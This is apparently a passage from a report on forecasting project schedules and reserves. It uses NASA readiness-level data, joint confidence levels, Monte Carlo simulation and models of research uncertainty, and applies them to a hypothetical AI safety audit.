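The median schedule overrun for rail projects, 20 percent, is almost the same as the median for Prince's missions. At the 80th percentile, rail, road and IT projects all overran their schedules by about 60 percent, which would extend the audit from 12 months to roughly 19. Going from an even chance of finishing on time to an 80 percent chance therefore adds far more time to the schedule than going from the bare estimate to an even chance.

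The table also shows how much an uplift can depend on the sample. The median cost overrun for rail fell by half between the 2004 figures, which were based on 46 projects, and the 2020 figures, which were based on 355. According to the UK government update, 20 to 30 similar past projects are enough for meaningful insights. That may be too few for the upper end of the distribution, since a reference class of 25 has only five projects above the 80th percentile.

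The choice of reference class matters even more than its size. The update's worldwide set of IT schedules has 1,318 projects, with a median overrun of zero. Its British subset has 36, with a median of 51 percent and an 80th percentile of 140 percent. A team that treated its audit as an IT project could defend a schedule of 19 months at 80 percent confidence with the worldwide figures, or almost 29 months with the British ones. Both classes are large enough by the update's standard, and the arithmetic doesn't show which is more similar to the audit. A team under pressure to promise an early date would have reason to prefer the worldwide figures.

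The evidence that the method improves forecasts is uneven. The update cites a study of 420 building projects in Turkey that found reference class forecasts of cost more accurate than conventional ones, especially early in a project. It also cites work on offshore wind farms with samples of only nine and ten. There is less experience with schedules than with costs. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that the British Treasury requires the method for costs, durations and benefits, but that the transport department has applied it only to costs.

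A team should also avoid correcting the same error twice. If the lead has already raised a private estimate of 10 months to 12 to allow for delay, adding 20.9 percent to the 12 counts some of that delay again. For this reason, the British researchers remove contingency from cost forecasts before comparing them with outcomes. The audit team should likewise write down its estimate before anyone pads it.

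### Slip by readiness level

Unlike the audit method, most of Prince's missions should have had fairly mature technology when measurement of their schedules began. Dubos and colleagues tried to measure how much that matters by comparing the technology readiness level at the start of 28 NASA programs with each program's final schedule slip. Because a program's components can be at different levels, they averaged the levels, weighting each component by its share of the cost, and rounded down. A program that averaged 4.62 counted as level 4.

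They then fitted a curve to the mean slip at each level:

mean slip = 8.29 · exp(−0.56 · TRL)

The result is the expected slip as a fraction of the planned duration. At level 4, it is 8.29 × exp(−0.56 × 4), or about 88 percent. Each step up the scale multiplies the expected slip by exp(−0.56), or about 0.57, which reduces it by about 43 percent.

A second curve, 20.47 · exp(−0.57 · TRL), describes the worst slip at each level. Its coefficient is about 2.5 times the first curve's, and it declines at almost the same rate, so the worst slip stays nearly 2.5 times the mean.

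| Level at start | Mean slip, observed | Mean slip, from the curve | Worst slip, from the curve | 12 months becomes, at the observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% | 21.4 months |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% | 18.8 months |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% | 14.4 months |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% | 14.3 months |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% | 12.8 months |

The audit method is at level 4, so its 12 months becomes about 21, six months after the planned release, or 37 in the worst case. Both figures are much higher than the 14.5 months from Prince's median because the audit method starts at a lower level. The two sources agree closely on missions at preliminary design review, which should be at about level 6. The curve gives a mean slip of 29 percent at that level, and Prince found a mean of 28.2 percent. The data sets are largely separate, since the figures that Dubos and colleagues used first appeared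 in 2003. A team at level 4 that bases its reserve on projects at level 6 will set one that is far too small.

Dubos and colleagues estimated that a program starting at level 6 needs a reserve of 43 percent for an 80 percent chance of finishing in time. A reserve of 40 percent would give that program nearly the same chance, but would give a program starting at level 4 only about a 20 percent chance. They assumed that slip follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. They chose this distribution for illustration, because 28 programs were too few to show the true shape. Because projects run very late but hardly ever very early, a symmetrical curve fits the record poorly, and the estimates are least reliable at high confidence levels.

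Delays also varied widely within each level. At every level, even level 4, at least one program finished almost exactly on time. Dubos and colleagues suspected that the on-time programs at the low levels had built large reserves into their first estimates, but they had no data to check this. A mean of 78 percent is therefore a reason to expect a long delay, but it doesn't predict the delay of any one program.

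Technology readiness alone cannot explain that spread. In *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio*, Dubos and Saleh later reached the same conclusion about schedule slips. They pointed to the number of instruments on a spacecraft, because one immature instrument can delay all the others. On SBIRS, a military satellite system, engineers made 39 design changes to the first infrared sensor, which arrived ten months late and put the rest of the schedule at risk. The hypothetical audit needs all three of its parts. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by month 14.5, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were ready by then.

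### Why the curve stops at level 4

Much alignment research starts below level 4, with an idea or a first proof of concept. Extending the formula to those levels would give a mean slip of about 154 percent for level 3 and 270 percent for level 2, which would turn a 12-month estimate into 30 or 44 months.

Those numbers are extrapolations, since all 28 programs started between levels 4 and 8. Dubos and colleagues chose an exponential curve partly for its simplicity and partly because they wanted slip to fall by smaller amounts at higher levels. Other shapes fit the data almost as well. The curve accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the mean slips, but there are only five means, and a straight line through them accounts for 90 percent. The two are hard to tell apart within the range of the data. At level 4, the line gives a slip of 72 percent and the curve 88. At level 2, the line gives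 108 percent and the curve 270, so the same 12-month estimate becomes 25 months with the line and 44 with the curve.

Even within its range, the curve is based on only about six programs per level, far fewer than the 20 to 30 that the British update recommends for a reference class. Dubos and colleagues themselves warned against reading much into the 94 percent figure.

*Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) uses the same 28 programs to re-examine Dubos and colleagues' claims about readiness and schedule risk, the probability distribution of slip, and how to model the two. *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients* (Conrow, 2011) raises the more basic objection that readiness levels are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance, which limits their usefulness. Level 6 is more mature than level 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may take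 three months and the step from 5 to 6 three years.

The objection applies to the curve in two ways, because an exponential in the level and a cost-weighted average of levels both treat every step as equal. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, also hold that the steps are uneven and can differ between technologies. The objection doesn't undermine the pattern in the five observed means, since slip falls as maturity rises however far apart the levels are. The coefficients 8.29 and −0.56 are less reliable because they depend on equal spacing, and a planner has little reason to expect them to hold for software, let alone for alignment research.

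The audit's expected duration also depends on whether its maturity level is an average or a minimum. Suppose the behavioral scenarios are at level 6 and take half the budget, while the interpretability tool and the records search are at level 4. Lavin and colleagues rate a method by its least mature part, which puts this one at level 4. The cost-weighted average is 5, which lowers the expected duration from about 21 months to 19. The 21-month estimate is right only if the average is also 4.

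For work at level 2 or 3, it may be more honest not to name a completion date. In 2007 testimony that Dubos and colleagues quote, GAO argued that "there is no way to estimate" how long a satellite will take while its critical technologies are at an early stage of discovery. On the same reasoning, GAO recommended in 2026 that the Defense Department start fast-track programs with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed. A safety team could similarly set a date for reaching level 4 or 5 and estimate the remaining work once it gets there. The later estimate would be more accurate and the recorded slip smaller, but reaching that level would still take months, and more capable models may arrive in the meantime.

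## Calculating a reserve from a confidence level

Past overruns show roughly how far a plan like the audit team's may slip, but not which part of the plan is likely to cause the delay. To find that part, planners run the plan itself through the kind of simulation that gave the house builder a 70 percent date of March 2. NASA has required a version of this method for its large projects since 2009, so there is some record of whether it helps.

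### From a task list to a date

The calculation starts with a network, which lists the tasks and records which ones must finish before others can start. The audit team can't test its method on the new model until it has finished the scenarios, the interpretability tool and the records search, and the training team has delivered the model. If any of these is late, the test moves too. But if a planner gives the test a fixed calendar date, the computer will start it on that date however late the tool is. NASA's *Joint Confidence Level (JCL) FAQ* advises projects to use as few fixed dates as possible.

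The planner then asks for optimistic, most likely and pessimistic durations for each task. Suppose the hypothetical team treats the whole audit as one task and estimates 9, 12 and 24 months. The simplest distribution that fits is a triangle, which rises from zero at 9 months to a peak at 12 and falls back to zero at 24. According to Prince, NASA's models typically use triangles too.

The stretch from 9 to 12 months makes up a fifth of the triangle's 15-month base, and a fifth of its area lies there. The team's "most likely" date therefore has only a 20 percent chance. For any month *t* from 12 to 24,

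chance of finishing by month *t* = 1 − (24 − *t*)² ÷ 180

where 180 is the width of the whole triangle (15) times the width of the part after the peak (12). Setting the chance to 0.7 gives *t* = 24 − √54, or about 16.7 months.

| Confidence level | Date (months) | Reserve on top of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | none |
| 50% | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16.7 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 18.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 19.8 | 7.8 |

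The release planned for month 15 has a 55 percent chance of happening on time. Raising confidence takes more time at higher levels. Going from 50 to 70 percent adds about two months, and going from 70 to 90 percent adds about three.

Some delays come from events that either happen or don't, which planners call discrete risks. They give each one a probability and an impact. If there is a 30 percent chance that the training team delivers the new model three months late, adding this risk to the triangle moves the 70 percent date from 16.7 months to 17.7. The planner should check whether the 24-month worst case already allowed for a late model. If it did, the calculation now counts that delay twice. The examples below assume that it did, so they keep the 9-to-24-month range without the extra risk.

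A planner who ignores correlation, the tendency of tasks to run long together, can make a forecast look more certain simply by dividing the plan into more tasks. Suppose the team splits the audit into four equal stages, one after another, each with a quarter of the original range. If the stages vary independently, a quick stage often offsets a slow one, and the totals bunch around 15 months. The 70 percent date falls from 16.7 months to about 15.8, and the 90 percent date from 19.8 to about 17.1, although the work has not changed. But a shortage of computing time, or a method that works less well than the team hoped, would slow all four stages at once. If the stages are perfectly correlated, the dates return to 16.7 and 19.8 months.

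Planners can use a formula for a single triangular distribution, but for hundreds of linked tasks they use Monte Carlo simulation, which relies on repeated random draws. For each task, the computer picks a number between 0 and 1 and finds the duration within which the task has that probability of finishing. In the audit's triangular distribution, a draw of 0.05 gives 10.5 months, 0.55 gives 15 and 0.80 gives 18. The computer also draws randomly to decide which discrete risks occur. It then works through the task network, records the project's finish date and starts again. After several thousand trials, the planner sorts the finish dates and finds the one that 70 percent of the trials met. With 10,000 trials, random variation typically moves the audit's 70 percent date by less than two days.

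### Parts that run in parallel

Treating the audit as one task hides the risk that a delay in any of its three parts will delay the whole audit, since the team develops the parts in parallel and needs all of them. Suppose each part has its own lead and the same range of 9, 12 and 24 months. A manager asks each lead for a date they have a 70 percent chance of meeting, gets 16.7 months from all three, and promises the audit for month 16.7. If the parts are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, so the manager will probably miss the date even though each lead gave a good estimate.

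For the whole audit to have a 70 percent chance, each part needs a chance of 89 percent (the cube root of 0.7). That moves the date to 19.5 months and raises the reserve from 4.7 months to 7.5. The effect grows with the number of parts:

| Parts that must all be ready | Chance that all are ready by month 16.7 | Chance each part needs | 70% date for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 16.7 months |
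| 2 | 49% | 84% | 18.6 months |
| 3 | 34% | 89% | 19.5 months |
| 5 | 17% | 93% | 20.5 months |
| 10 | 3% | 96% | 21.5 months |

In an ordinary plan, three 12-month tasks that run side by side take 12 months. But if each has an independent 20 percent chance of finishing by then, the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or less than 1 percent.

Correlation raises the chance of having every part on time here, whereas in a chain of stages it pushed the late dates later. Parts that share staff and computing tend to be late together, so all of them are on time in more of the runs. With complete correlation, the chance of having all three by month 16.7 returns to 70 percent. A real team's chance would be between 34 and 70 percent, and the team would have to guess where in that range.

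A manager can also reduce the number of parts required for the milestone. If any two of the three were sufficient, the chance of meeting it by month 16.7 would be 78 percent, even if the parts were independent. The audit would be weaker, and the company would need to decide in advance whether two parts are enough to support a release.

### NASA's 70 percent rule

The same multiplication applies to time and money. A project with a 70 percent chance of meeting its schedule and a 70 percent chance of meeting its budget has only a 49 percent chance of meeting both, if the two are independent. NASA therefore uses the joint confidence level (JCL). A primer by NASA (2012) describes a chart with one dot per trial, placed by its finish date and cost. The JCL is the share of dots that fall within both targets. Many pairs of targets give a JCL of 70 percent, so a project can accept a later date in exchange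 for a smaller budget, or the reverse.

NASA had tried a similar technique in the 1960s, called PERT, which used optimistic, most likely and pessimistic estimates. It phased PERT out in 1967 after concluding that the gain in accuracy did not justify the cost, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015). The agency returned to the idea in 2004 with a 70 percent confidence level for cost alone, and added the schedule in 2009.

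NASA's project rules, as issued in December 2024, require any project expected to cost more than $250 million to calculate a joint cost and schedule confidence level (JCL) at key decision point C, the review that sets the baseline. NASA then plans and budgets the project at the 70 percent level and funds it at no less than the 50 percent level. A senior official can approve lower levels but must justify the exception in writing. Projects of $1 billion or more must also calculate a JCL one stage earlier and update it at a later design review. A project that gets a new baseline needs a new JCL.

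The management agreement is set at a confidence level of 50 percent or above and the agency baseline commitment normally at 70 percent, and headquarters holds the reserve between the two. For the invented audit, treated as one task, the lead would work to month 14.5 and control two and a half months of reserve. The company's leadership would promise completion by month 16.7 and hold the remaining two months or so of reserve.

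Bitten and Hunt argue in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting NASA Science* that a manager with more money tends to find a use for it, such as one more test. They compare this to drivers who follow other cars more closely once they have antilock brakes. For this reason, NASA does not give the whole reserve to the manager, and money held above the project can go to whichever project runs short. This does not always work, as GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) shows in the case of IMAP, a space probe that launched three months ahead of its committed date with $22.2 million of its development reserve unspent. The project moved the money into its own operations phase, where a little over half covered cost increases and the rest became a new reserve.

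Pooling works less well for time. If one project finishes two months early, another can't use those months, except that some of the staff may become free to help. An AI company with several safety projects could have them share a reserve of people or computing, but each project would still need its own reserve of time.

An organization can also calculate a 70 percent date and then plan around an earlier one. In December 2023, NASA set a 70 percent date of February 2028 for the lunar lander that SpaceX is developing, but the agency later still planned to land astronauts in September 2026. SpaceNews pointed out that, by NASA's own analysis, the lander had a nearly one-in-three chance of being at least a year and a half late. NASA changed its lunar plans in February 2026 and now schedules the first landing for early 2028. Officials told GAO that the main aims of the change were to fly the rocket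 more often and to reduce risk, but the new date is close to the 70 percent date.

### Choosing the level

The NASA Office of Inspector General found that when NASA began requiring a 70 percent confidence level, there was "little rationale" for that figure other than earlier practice. NASA's cost analysts later studied the question, and Bitten and Hunt report the results.

Bitten and Hunt simulated 20 years of small, medium and large NASA science missions, in which an overrun on one mission could delay others. They first tested a 20 percent confidence level, which they say is roughly where NASA used to budget and which matches the invented team's 12-month estimate. At that level, the missions cost 47 percent more than planned, and 76 percent of them exceeded the 15 percent limit on cost growth that triggers a report to Congress. At the 70 percent level, the missions cost 11 percent more than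 planned, and 23 percent exceeded the limit. The number of missions launched was about the same at every level from 55 to 70 percent, as long as the projects themselves were funded at the 50 percent level or lower. Bitten and Hunt therefore favored 70 percent, which kept missions closest to plan without reducing the number of launches.

The best confidence levels depended on the mix of projects. When all the missions were identical, budgeting at 55 percent and funding at 40 percent worked best. For a single large mission that couldn't share money with others, budgeting at 50 percent or lower could cost less on average, but the mission would exceed the cost limit more often. These results come from a model, and Hunt worked in the NASA division responsible for the rule. They do show that 70 percent suits a particular kind of portfolio rather than all portfolios.

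In 2011, a House committee urged NASA to stop making exceptions to the 70 percent confidence standard. But the Inspector General later argued in an audit that the standard might not suit programs that consist of one large project, because they can't draw on money left over from other projects.

A company with one audit is also in that position, but it shouldn't copy the lower level. Bitten and Hunt compared costs and launch dates but left out the harm a late project might do, which is the main consideration for a safety technique.

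There is a standard way to include it. Suppose each month that the audit runs past its promised date costs the company *L*, and each month that a finished audit sits waiting for the promised date costs *W*. Moving the promise one day later costs a day of *W* if the audit would have been ready, and saves a day of *L* if it would not. The best date is the one at which the two balance:

confidence level = *L* ÷ (*L* + *W*)

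If a month of lateness is as bad as a month of waiting, the level is 50 percent and the date is month 14.5. If lateness is nine times as bad, the level is 90 percent and the date is month 19.8. The 70 percent date makes sense if lateness is about 2.3 times as bad as waiting. People may disagree about *L* and *W*, but they will be disagreeing about consequences rather than about which percentage sounds more prudent.

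The formula assumes that harm builds up month by month, but some harm arrives all at once. If the company will release its model on the promised date whether or not the audit is finished, finishing one day late is as bad as finishing six months late. The team then has to choose a date by weighing a fixed loss against extra months of waiting. With the audit's triangular distribution, the 70 percent date is right if an unaudited release is as bad as about nine months of waiting, and the 90 percent date is right if it is as bad as 19 months.

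When the possible harm is very large, both versions give a confidence level close to 100 percent. The 99 percent date for the audit is month 22.7, which depends almost entirely on the team's guess that the audit could not take longer than 24 months.

A confidence level also doesn't measure the size of a miss. Smart (2010), in a presentation to cost estimators, made this point by comparing NASA's rule to the "value at risk" measure that banks use. A budget at the 70th percentile has a 30 percent chance of an overrun, which could be small or large. In the audit's triangular distribution, a team that misses month 16.7 misses it by two and a half months on average. A different distribution could have the same 70 percent date and a much larger average miss.

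### Whether the rule worked

The Inspector General's audit was cautiously positive. By August 2015, ten projects with a JCL had launched. Five had gone over their development budgets, but only two by more than 10 percent. In the decade before the rule, 17 of 20 large projects went over budget, and the average cost growth was 53 percent.

Several things weaken the comparison. Most of the ten projects were smaller and simpler than those that followed. Three did their JCL only when NASA gave them a new baseline, after much of the trouble had surfaced. One of these, the Mars Science Laboratory, counts as 3 percent over budget but cost 83 percent more than its 2006 baseline. Managers of MAVEN, a Mars orbiter that came in 17 percent under budget, credited mature technology, stable leadership and an early grasp of the risks. If the confidence levels had been accurate, no more than about three of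 the ten should have gone over budget, but with so few projects, the difference between three and five doesn't mean much.

Prince's comparison, which covers schedules as well, found no effect:

| | Missions | Mean schedule slip | Median schedule slip | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a JCL | 13 | 29.1% | 18.8% | 32.5 points |
| Without a JCL | 25 | 27.7% | 21.9% | 26.9 points |

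The difference between the means is far from statistically significant, but with 13 missions in one group and slips that vary this much, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 23, so the JCL might have removed most of the average slip or nearly doubled it.

NASA's science directorate found lower cost growth for many of the same missions because it started from a different baseline. Prince measured from the project's own estimate at its preliminary design review, whereas the directorate measured from the agency baseline commitment. NASA sets that commitment a little later using the JCL, and it includes the reserve. For the 13 missions in the directorate's main group, average cost growth was 20.4 percent by Prince's measure and 4.5 percent by the directorate's.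 Adding two missions, including the Mars Science Laboratory, raises the figures to 26.0 and 11.6 percent.

Both results can be true. Project teams seem to have kept underestimating by about as much as before, while NASA added a reserve that covered most of the gap. A company that adopts such a rule might make more reliable promises, but it shouldn't expect its researchers' estimates to improve. Prince did not draw this conclusion, and called for more research to reconcile the two sets of figures. Prince also noted anecdotal evidence that the JCL leads managers and executives to make better decisions, although the data did not prove that it improves estimates.

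The directorate's figures are for cost, and there is no matching comparison for schedules. NASA's four late projects all received new baselines, for which its rules require a new JCL, and all four have missed the new date or expect to. If each project had a 70 percent chance of meeting its new date, and the projects were independent, all four would miss less than 1 percent of the time. But these are the worst cases among 18 projects, and NASA may have accepted lower confidence levels for some of them, so we can't judge from them how the rule performs in general.

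### Ranges that are too narrow

The arithmetic in a Monte Carlo simulation is rarely the problem. As the audit example showed, luck in 10,000 draws moves the 70 percent date by a day or two. Changing the team's pessimistic guess moves it by months:

| Pessimistic duration | Chance of finishing in 12 months | 70% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 33% | 14.0 months | 15.7 months |
| 24 months | 20% | 16.7 months | 19.8 months |
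| 30 months | 14% | 19.4 months | 23.9 months |
| 37 months | 11% | 22.5 months | 28.6 months |

People are not good at estimating a pessimistic duration. Fewer than half of the thesis students in Buehler and colleagues' study finished by the date they had predicted if everything went badly. The word "pessimistic" is also ambiguous. A researcher who says 24 months may mean a duration the team would exceed one time in ten, not an absolute limit. If so, and if the team also has a one-in-ten chance of finishing in under 9 months, the triangle has to extend from about 4.6 to 31 months, and the 70 percent date moves from 16.7 to 18.8 months.

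The Inspector General's office examined nine NASA projects in depth and found significant weaknesses in the inputs of five. On ICESat-2, a satellite that measures ice, analysts based the ranges on interviews with team members, few of whom understood what uncertainty meant in this kind of analysis. Independent reviewers offered data on past overruns in similar projects, but the project team chose not to rely on that data. Using the team's own judgment instead is close to the internal approach that Kahneman and Tversky described. The team had badly underestimated how hard the main instrument would be to build, and the project's baseline cost later rose from about $860 million to $1.1 billion.

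On LADEE, a Moon orbiter, team members were too optimistic about their own parts and reported too few risks. An outside organization added risks from earlier missions, and its estimate was $27 million higher and eight months longer. Managers of OCO-2, a satellite that measures carbon dioxide, left out the risk of trouble with its rocket, even though the same type of rocket had already failed while carrying the satellite's predecessor. When another rocket of that type failed in March 2011, OCO-2 had to switch rockets, which delayed its planned launch by two years. The audit team could make the same mistake by modeling its own research carefully but leaving out the training run that the research depends on.

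The closest case to the invented audit is probably SGSS, an upgrade to the ground stations NASA uses to communicate with spacecraft. It involved a lot of new software, developed and integrated at the same time, and the team had no similar work to compare it with. The team identified the right risks but greatly underestimated their size. It based its ranges on the contractor's early productivity, which then fell. The project ran 27 months late and $345.7 million over budget.

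Planners can also adjust the inputs until they get the answer they want. According to the Inspector General's audit, several projects used the JCL to confirm an estimate they already had. In the invented audit, managers could raise the chance of meeting the planned release in month 15 from 55 to 70 percent, without doing any more research, by persuading the team to lower its worst case from 24 months to a little over 20. The auditors recommended that NASA's software log changes to the inputs so that reviewers could ask about them. NASA declined and proposed other features for checking the data.

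Experience with the method helps little if nobody checks the results. In *Being Certain about Uncertainty*, Prince (2017) recalls asking NASA cost analysts for a risk analysis and getting blank stares. They could do the mathematics, but they had no way to judge whether the answer was any good.

One way to judge whether ranges are wide enough is to count how often finished projects stayed within their stated levels. Acquisition Talk's *Why are analysts complicit in cost and schedule growth?* (2020) quotes Christian Smart, who checked ten projects that had had a cost risk analysis. Eight cost more than their 90th-percentile estimates, while accurate analyses would have produced about one such overrun. Smart reports the same pattern in schedule analyses, though with even less of a track record. Ten projects are a small sample, and Smart may not have picked them at random, but ranges of the right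 width would almost never produce eight misses in ten. If the audit's range were equally wrong, the chance of meeting its 90 percent date would be closer to 20 percent.

An AI company has finished few safety projects, so it has to check its ranges against other organizations' results. If the audit slipped by the average that Dubos and colleagues found for NASA programs at readiness level 4, it would take 21.4 months. The team's triangle gives a 96 percent chance of finishing by then. So either the audit is much less prone to delay than the average NASA program at that level, or the range is too narrow. The team may have good reasons to expect less delay, such as software being easier to change than a spacecraft, but it should have to state them.

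If the team has none, it can take the pessimistic value from the historical record. The Inspector General's audit similarly recommended that NASA require projects to use historical data when they set their ranges. On Dubos and colleagues' curve, the worst slip at level 4 corresponds to 37 months, which gives a 70 percent date of 22.5 months (the bottom row of the table). The reserve then grows from 4.7 months to 10.5, almost as long as the original estimate. Even this triangle ends at 37 months, so it makes no allowance for a research problem that the team never solves.

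## Whether research durations behave like engineering schedules

The calculations so far all assume that the audit team knows roughly what it has to do and is unsure only how long it will take. Research may not be like that. The team could spend a year on its tool for detecting concealed aims without knowing whether next month's idea will work, or whether any idea ever will. Extra time helps a lot in some of these situations and not at all in others.

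### Three models of a research task

The simplest model treats research as a list of known tasks. In this model, delays grow roughly in proportion to the work, so a percentage uplift covers most of them. The audit's triangular distribution, which runs from 9 to 24 months, fits this model because it assumes the team is certain to finish.

In a search, the team tries one idea after another, and every month has the same chance of success, however many ideas have already failed. Suppose a search has the same median as the triangle, 14.5 months. Its chance of success is then about 4.7 percent a month, and

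chance of finishing by month *t* = 1 − 0.5^(*t* ÷ 14.5)

This search has a 35 percent chance of succeeding within nine months, which is too little time to finish the known tasks. But it could also take years, and its chance of success doesn't reach 90 percent until month 48.

The approach may also be a dead end. If it fails with probability *q*, no amount of time raises the confidence level above 1 − *q*. Suppose *q* is 0.4 and the time a working approach takes follows the triangular distribution. The chance of finishing by any given month is then 60 percent of the chance given by that distribution, so the team can't reach a 70 percent confidence level however long it waits.

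| Model | 50% date | 70% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tasks | 14.5 months | 16.7 months | 19.8 months |
| Search | 14.5 months | 25.2 months | 48.2 months |
| Possible dead end (*q* = 0.4) | 18.5 months | never | never |

Reaching 90 percent confidence requires adding about eight months of reserve to the 12-month estimate for known tasks and three years for a search, even though both have the same median duration.

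The models also differ in what the team should expect if it reaches a given month without success, as the table below shows.

| Months without success | Known tasks: median time left | Search: median time left | Possible dead end: chance it will ever work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 months | 14.5 months | 60% |
| 12 | 3.5 months | 14.5 months | 55% |
| 15 | 2.6 months | 14.5 months | 40% |
| 18 | 1.8 months | 14.5 months | 23% |
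| 21 | 0.9 months | 14.5 months | 7% |

If a project consists of known tasks, a late team is probably close to finishing, and giving it a few more months is worthwhile. If the project is a search, the time already spent doesn't bring the end any closer. If the approach might be a dead end, each month without a result is further evidence that it doesn't work. A researcher who says at month 18 that the tool is "nearly there" is assuming that the project consists of known tasks, perhaps without realizing it.

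### Adding a second approach

If an approach may be a dead end, adding a second one can raise the chance of success more than extra time on the first could. When two independent approaches each have a 40 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one works is 84 percent. A team that runs them side by side reaches 70 percent confidence at month 17.3. If it works on the first until month 24 and only then starts the second, it doesn't reach 70 percent until about month 38.

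A second independent team also halves every date in a search, moving the 70 percent date from month 25 to month 12.6. It helps much less with known tasks, moving the 70 percent date from month 16.7 to month 14.1, and the gain would be smaller still if a shortage of computing power delayed both teams.

Trying several approaches helps less if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that new models conceal their aims in a way that no current method can detect, which would make every approach fail. If each approach fails 40 percent of the time overall, and the approaches otherwise fail independently, then the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 75 percent. Adding more approaches could not raise that chance above 80 percent.

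The economist Richard Nelson showed in 1961 that a second attempt can save money. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which then needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months. The table gives the expected totals.

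| Plan | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Nelson compared only the plans with prototypes built at the same time. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best of those plans. Scherer added the last row, in which the developer stops at the first good design, and noted that this plan is the cheapest but also the slowest. The more valuable an early finish is, the stronger the case for working in parallel. Learning favors running trials one at a time, because a team that waits for one result can use it to design the next trial.

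In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel work when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment research probably meets the last condition more easily than aircraft development, since a team can often try a method on an existing model before building the full tool.

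When each project is unlikely to succeed, a sponsor needs many of them to be confident that one will. In Scherer's example, each project has a 5 percent chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest plan over six periods starts with 6 projects and, as long as none succeeds, adds 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 more, for a total of 60.

Backing several approaches also protects a program if it ranks them wrongly. The US atomic bomb program initially supported five ways of producing the nuclear material and carried four into production. According to Scherer, the perceived ranking of these approaches changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and the program cancelled their production plant less than a year later.

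### What past projects show

Marshall and Meckling's RAND paper *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962) compared early forecasts for US weapon systems with what happened. The ten systems for which dates were available entered service two years late on average, taking an average of 1.5 times as long as forecast (range 1.1 to 2.5). With the same average overrun, an audit planned for 12 months would take 18.

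The work on these ten systems looks more like a list of known tasks than a search. If the durations had followed the search model with a median of 1.5 times the forecast, about four should have been below 1.1 times the forecast. None were, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time under that model.

A standard uplift would have helped only partly. If planners had multiplied every forecast by 1.5, the systems would still have ranged from about 27 percent early to 67 percent late. Marshall and Meckling stressed that a large error remains after correcting for bias.

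The sample also favors the known-tasks model in two ways. It contains only systems that entered service, so it can't show how often an approach was a dead end. And Marshall and Meckling deliberately studied the stage at which engineers turn tested ideas into usable equipment, which includes developing a new jet aircraft but not the first jet engine.

Cost figures for 22 systems suggest that forecasts get worse as projects move away from tested ideas. Technical experts sorted the systems by the size of the advance each one attempted, and two analysts separately adjusted the production costs for inflation and the number of units built. The latest cost estimates averaged 1.3 or 1.4 times the earliest for small advances, depending on the analyst, and 1.7 or 1.8 times for medium ones. For large advances they averaged 3.4 or 5.0 times the earliest, and both analysts found that individual systems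 ranged from no growth to more than six times the first estimate. Both the average error and the spread increased with the size of the advance, so a single uplift would have suited the ambitious projects badly.

The contractors faced heavier penalties for missing performance requirements than for missing dates, so when something went wrong, they usually delivered late. A safety team with a fixed release date is under the opposite pressure, so its problems may lead to a weaker audit that still finishes on time.

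*IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) used a larger sample that extended further into research, covering 4,294 completed projects that US defense contractors had chosen for themselves. Most were small, and a typical project took about a year and a half of one professional's time. Basic research projects typically lasted 1.8 years, applied research 1.6 and development 1.4.

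The durations were close to lognormal, a distribution with a long tail of slow projects. Under this distribution, the chance that an unfinished project will finish soon rises at first and later falls. For development projects, that chance peaked at about a year and a half. The rise is consistent with a team working through a list of known tasks, where each completed task brings the end closer. The fall may occur because the easy projects have finished and only the hard ones remain. An audit team that has run far past its planned finish date should therefore become less confident about finishing next month.

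Lichtenberg also measured how far expected durations differed from actual ones. The errors varied most for basic research, but only modestly more than for development. If the errors are lognormal too, a development project with the audit's median of 14.5 months would have a 90 percent date of about 27 months, and a basic research project with the same median about 30. Both fall between the known-tasks figure of 20 months and the search figure of 48.

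This suggests that the label "research" doesn't by itself justify a three-year reserve. But only 41 basic research projects had both dates, and some forecasts may have come from partway through the work, when forecasting is easier. Contractors may also have marked a project as completed when its funding ended, even if it had produced no result. Like the sample of weapon systems, this one leaves out abandoned projects.

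Meadows and Marquis (1968) included failures in their study of 144 projects at five industrial laboratories, *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*. They found that forecasting errors typically led a firm to spend more than half of its development budget on products that never succeeded. Not all of these failures were technical, since some products worked but did not sell and some projects stopped for lack of staff. Even so, a model in which every project eventually succeeds doesn't describe these laboratories.

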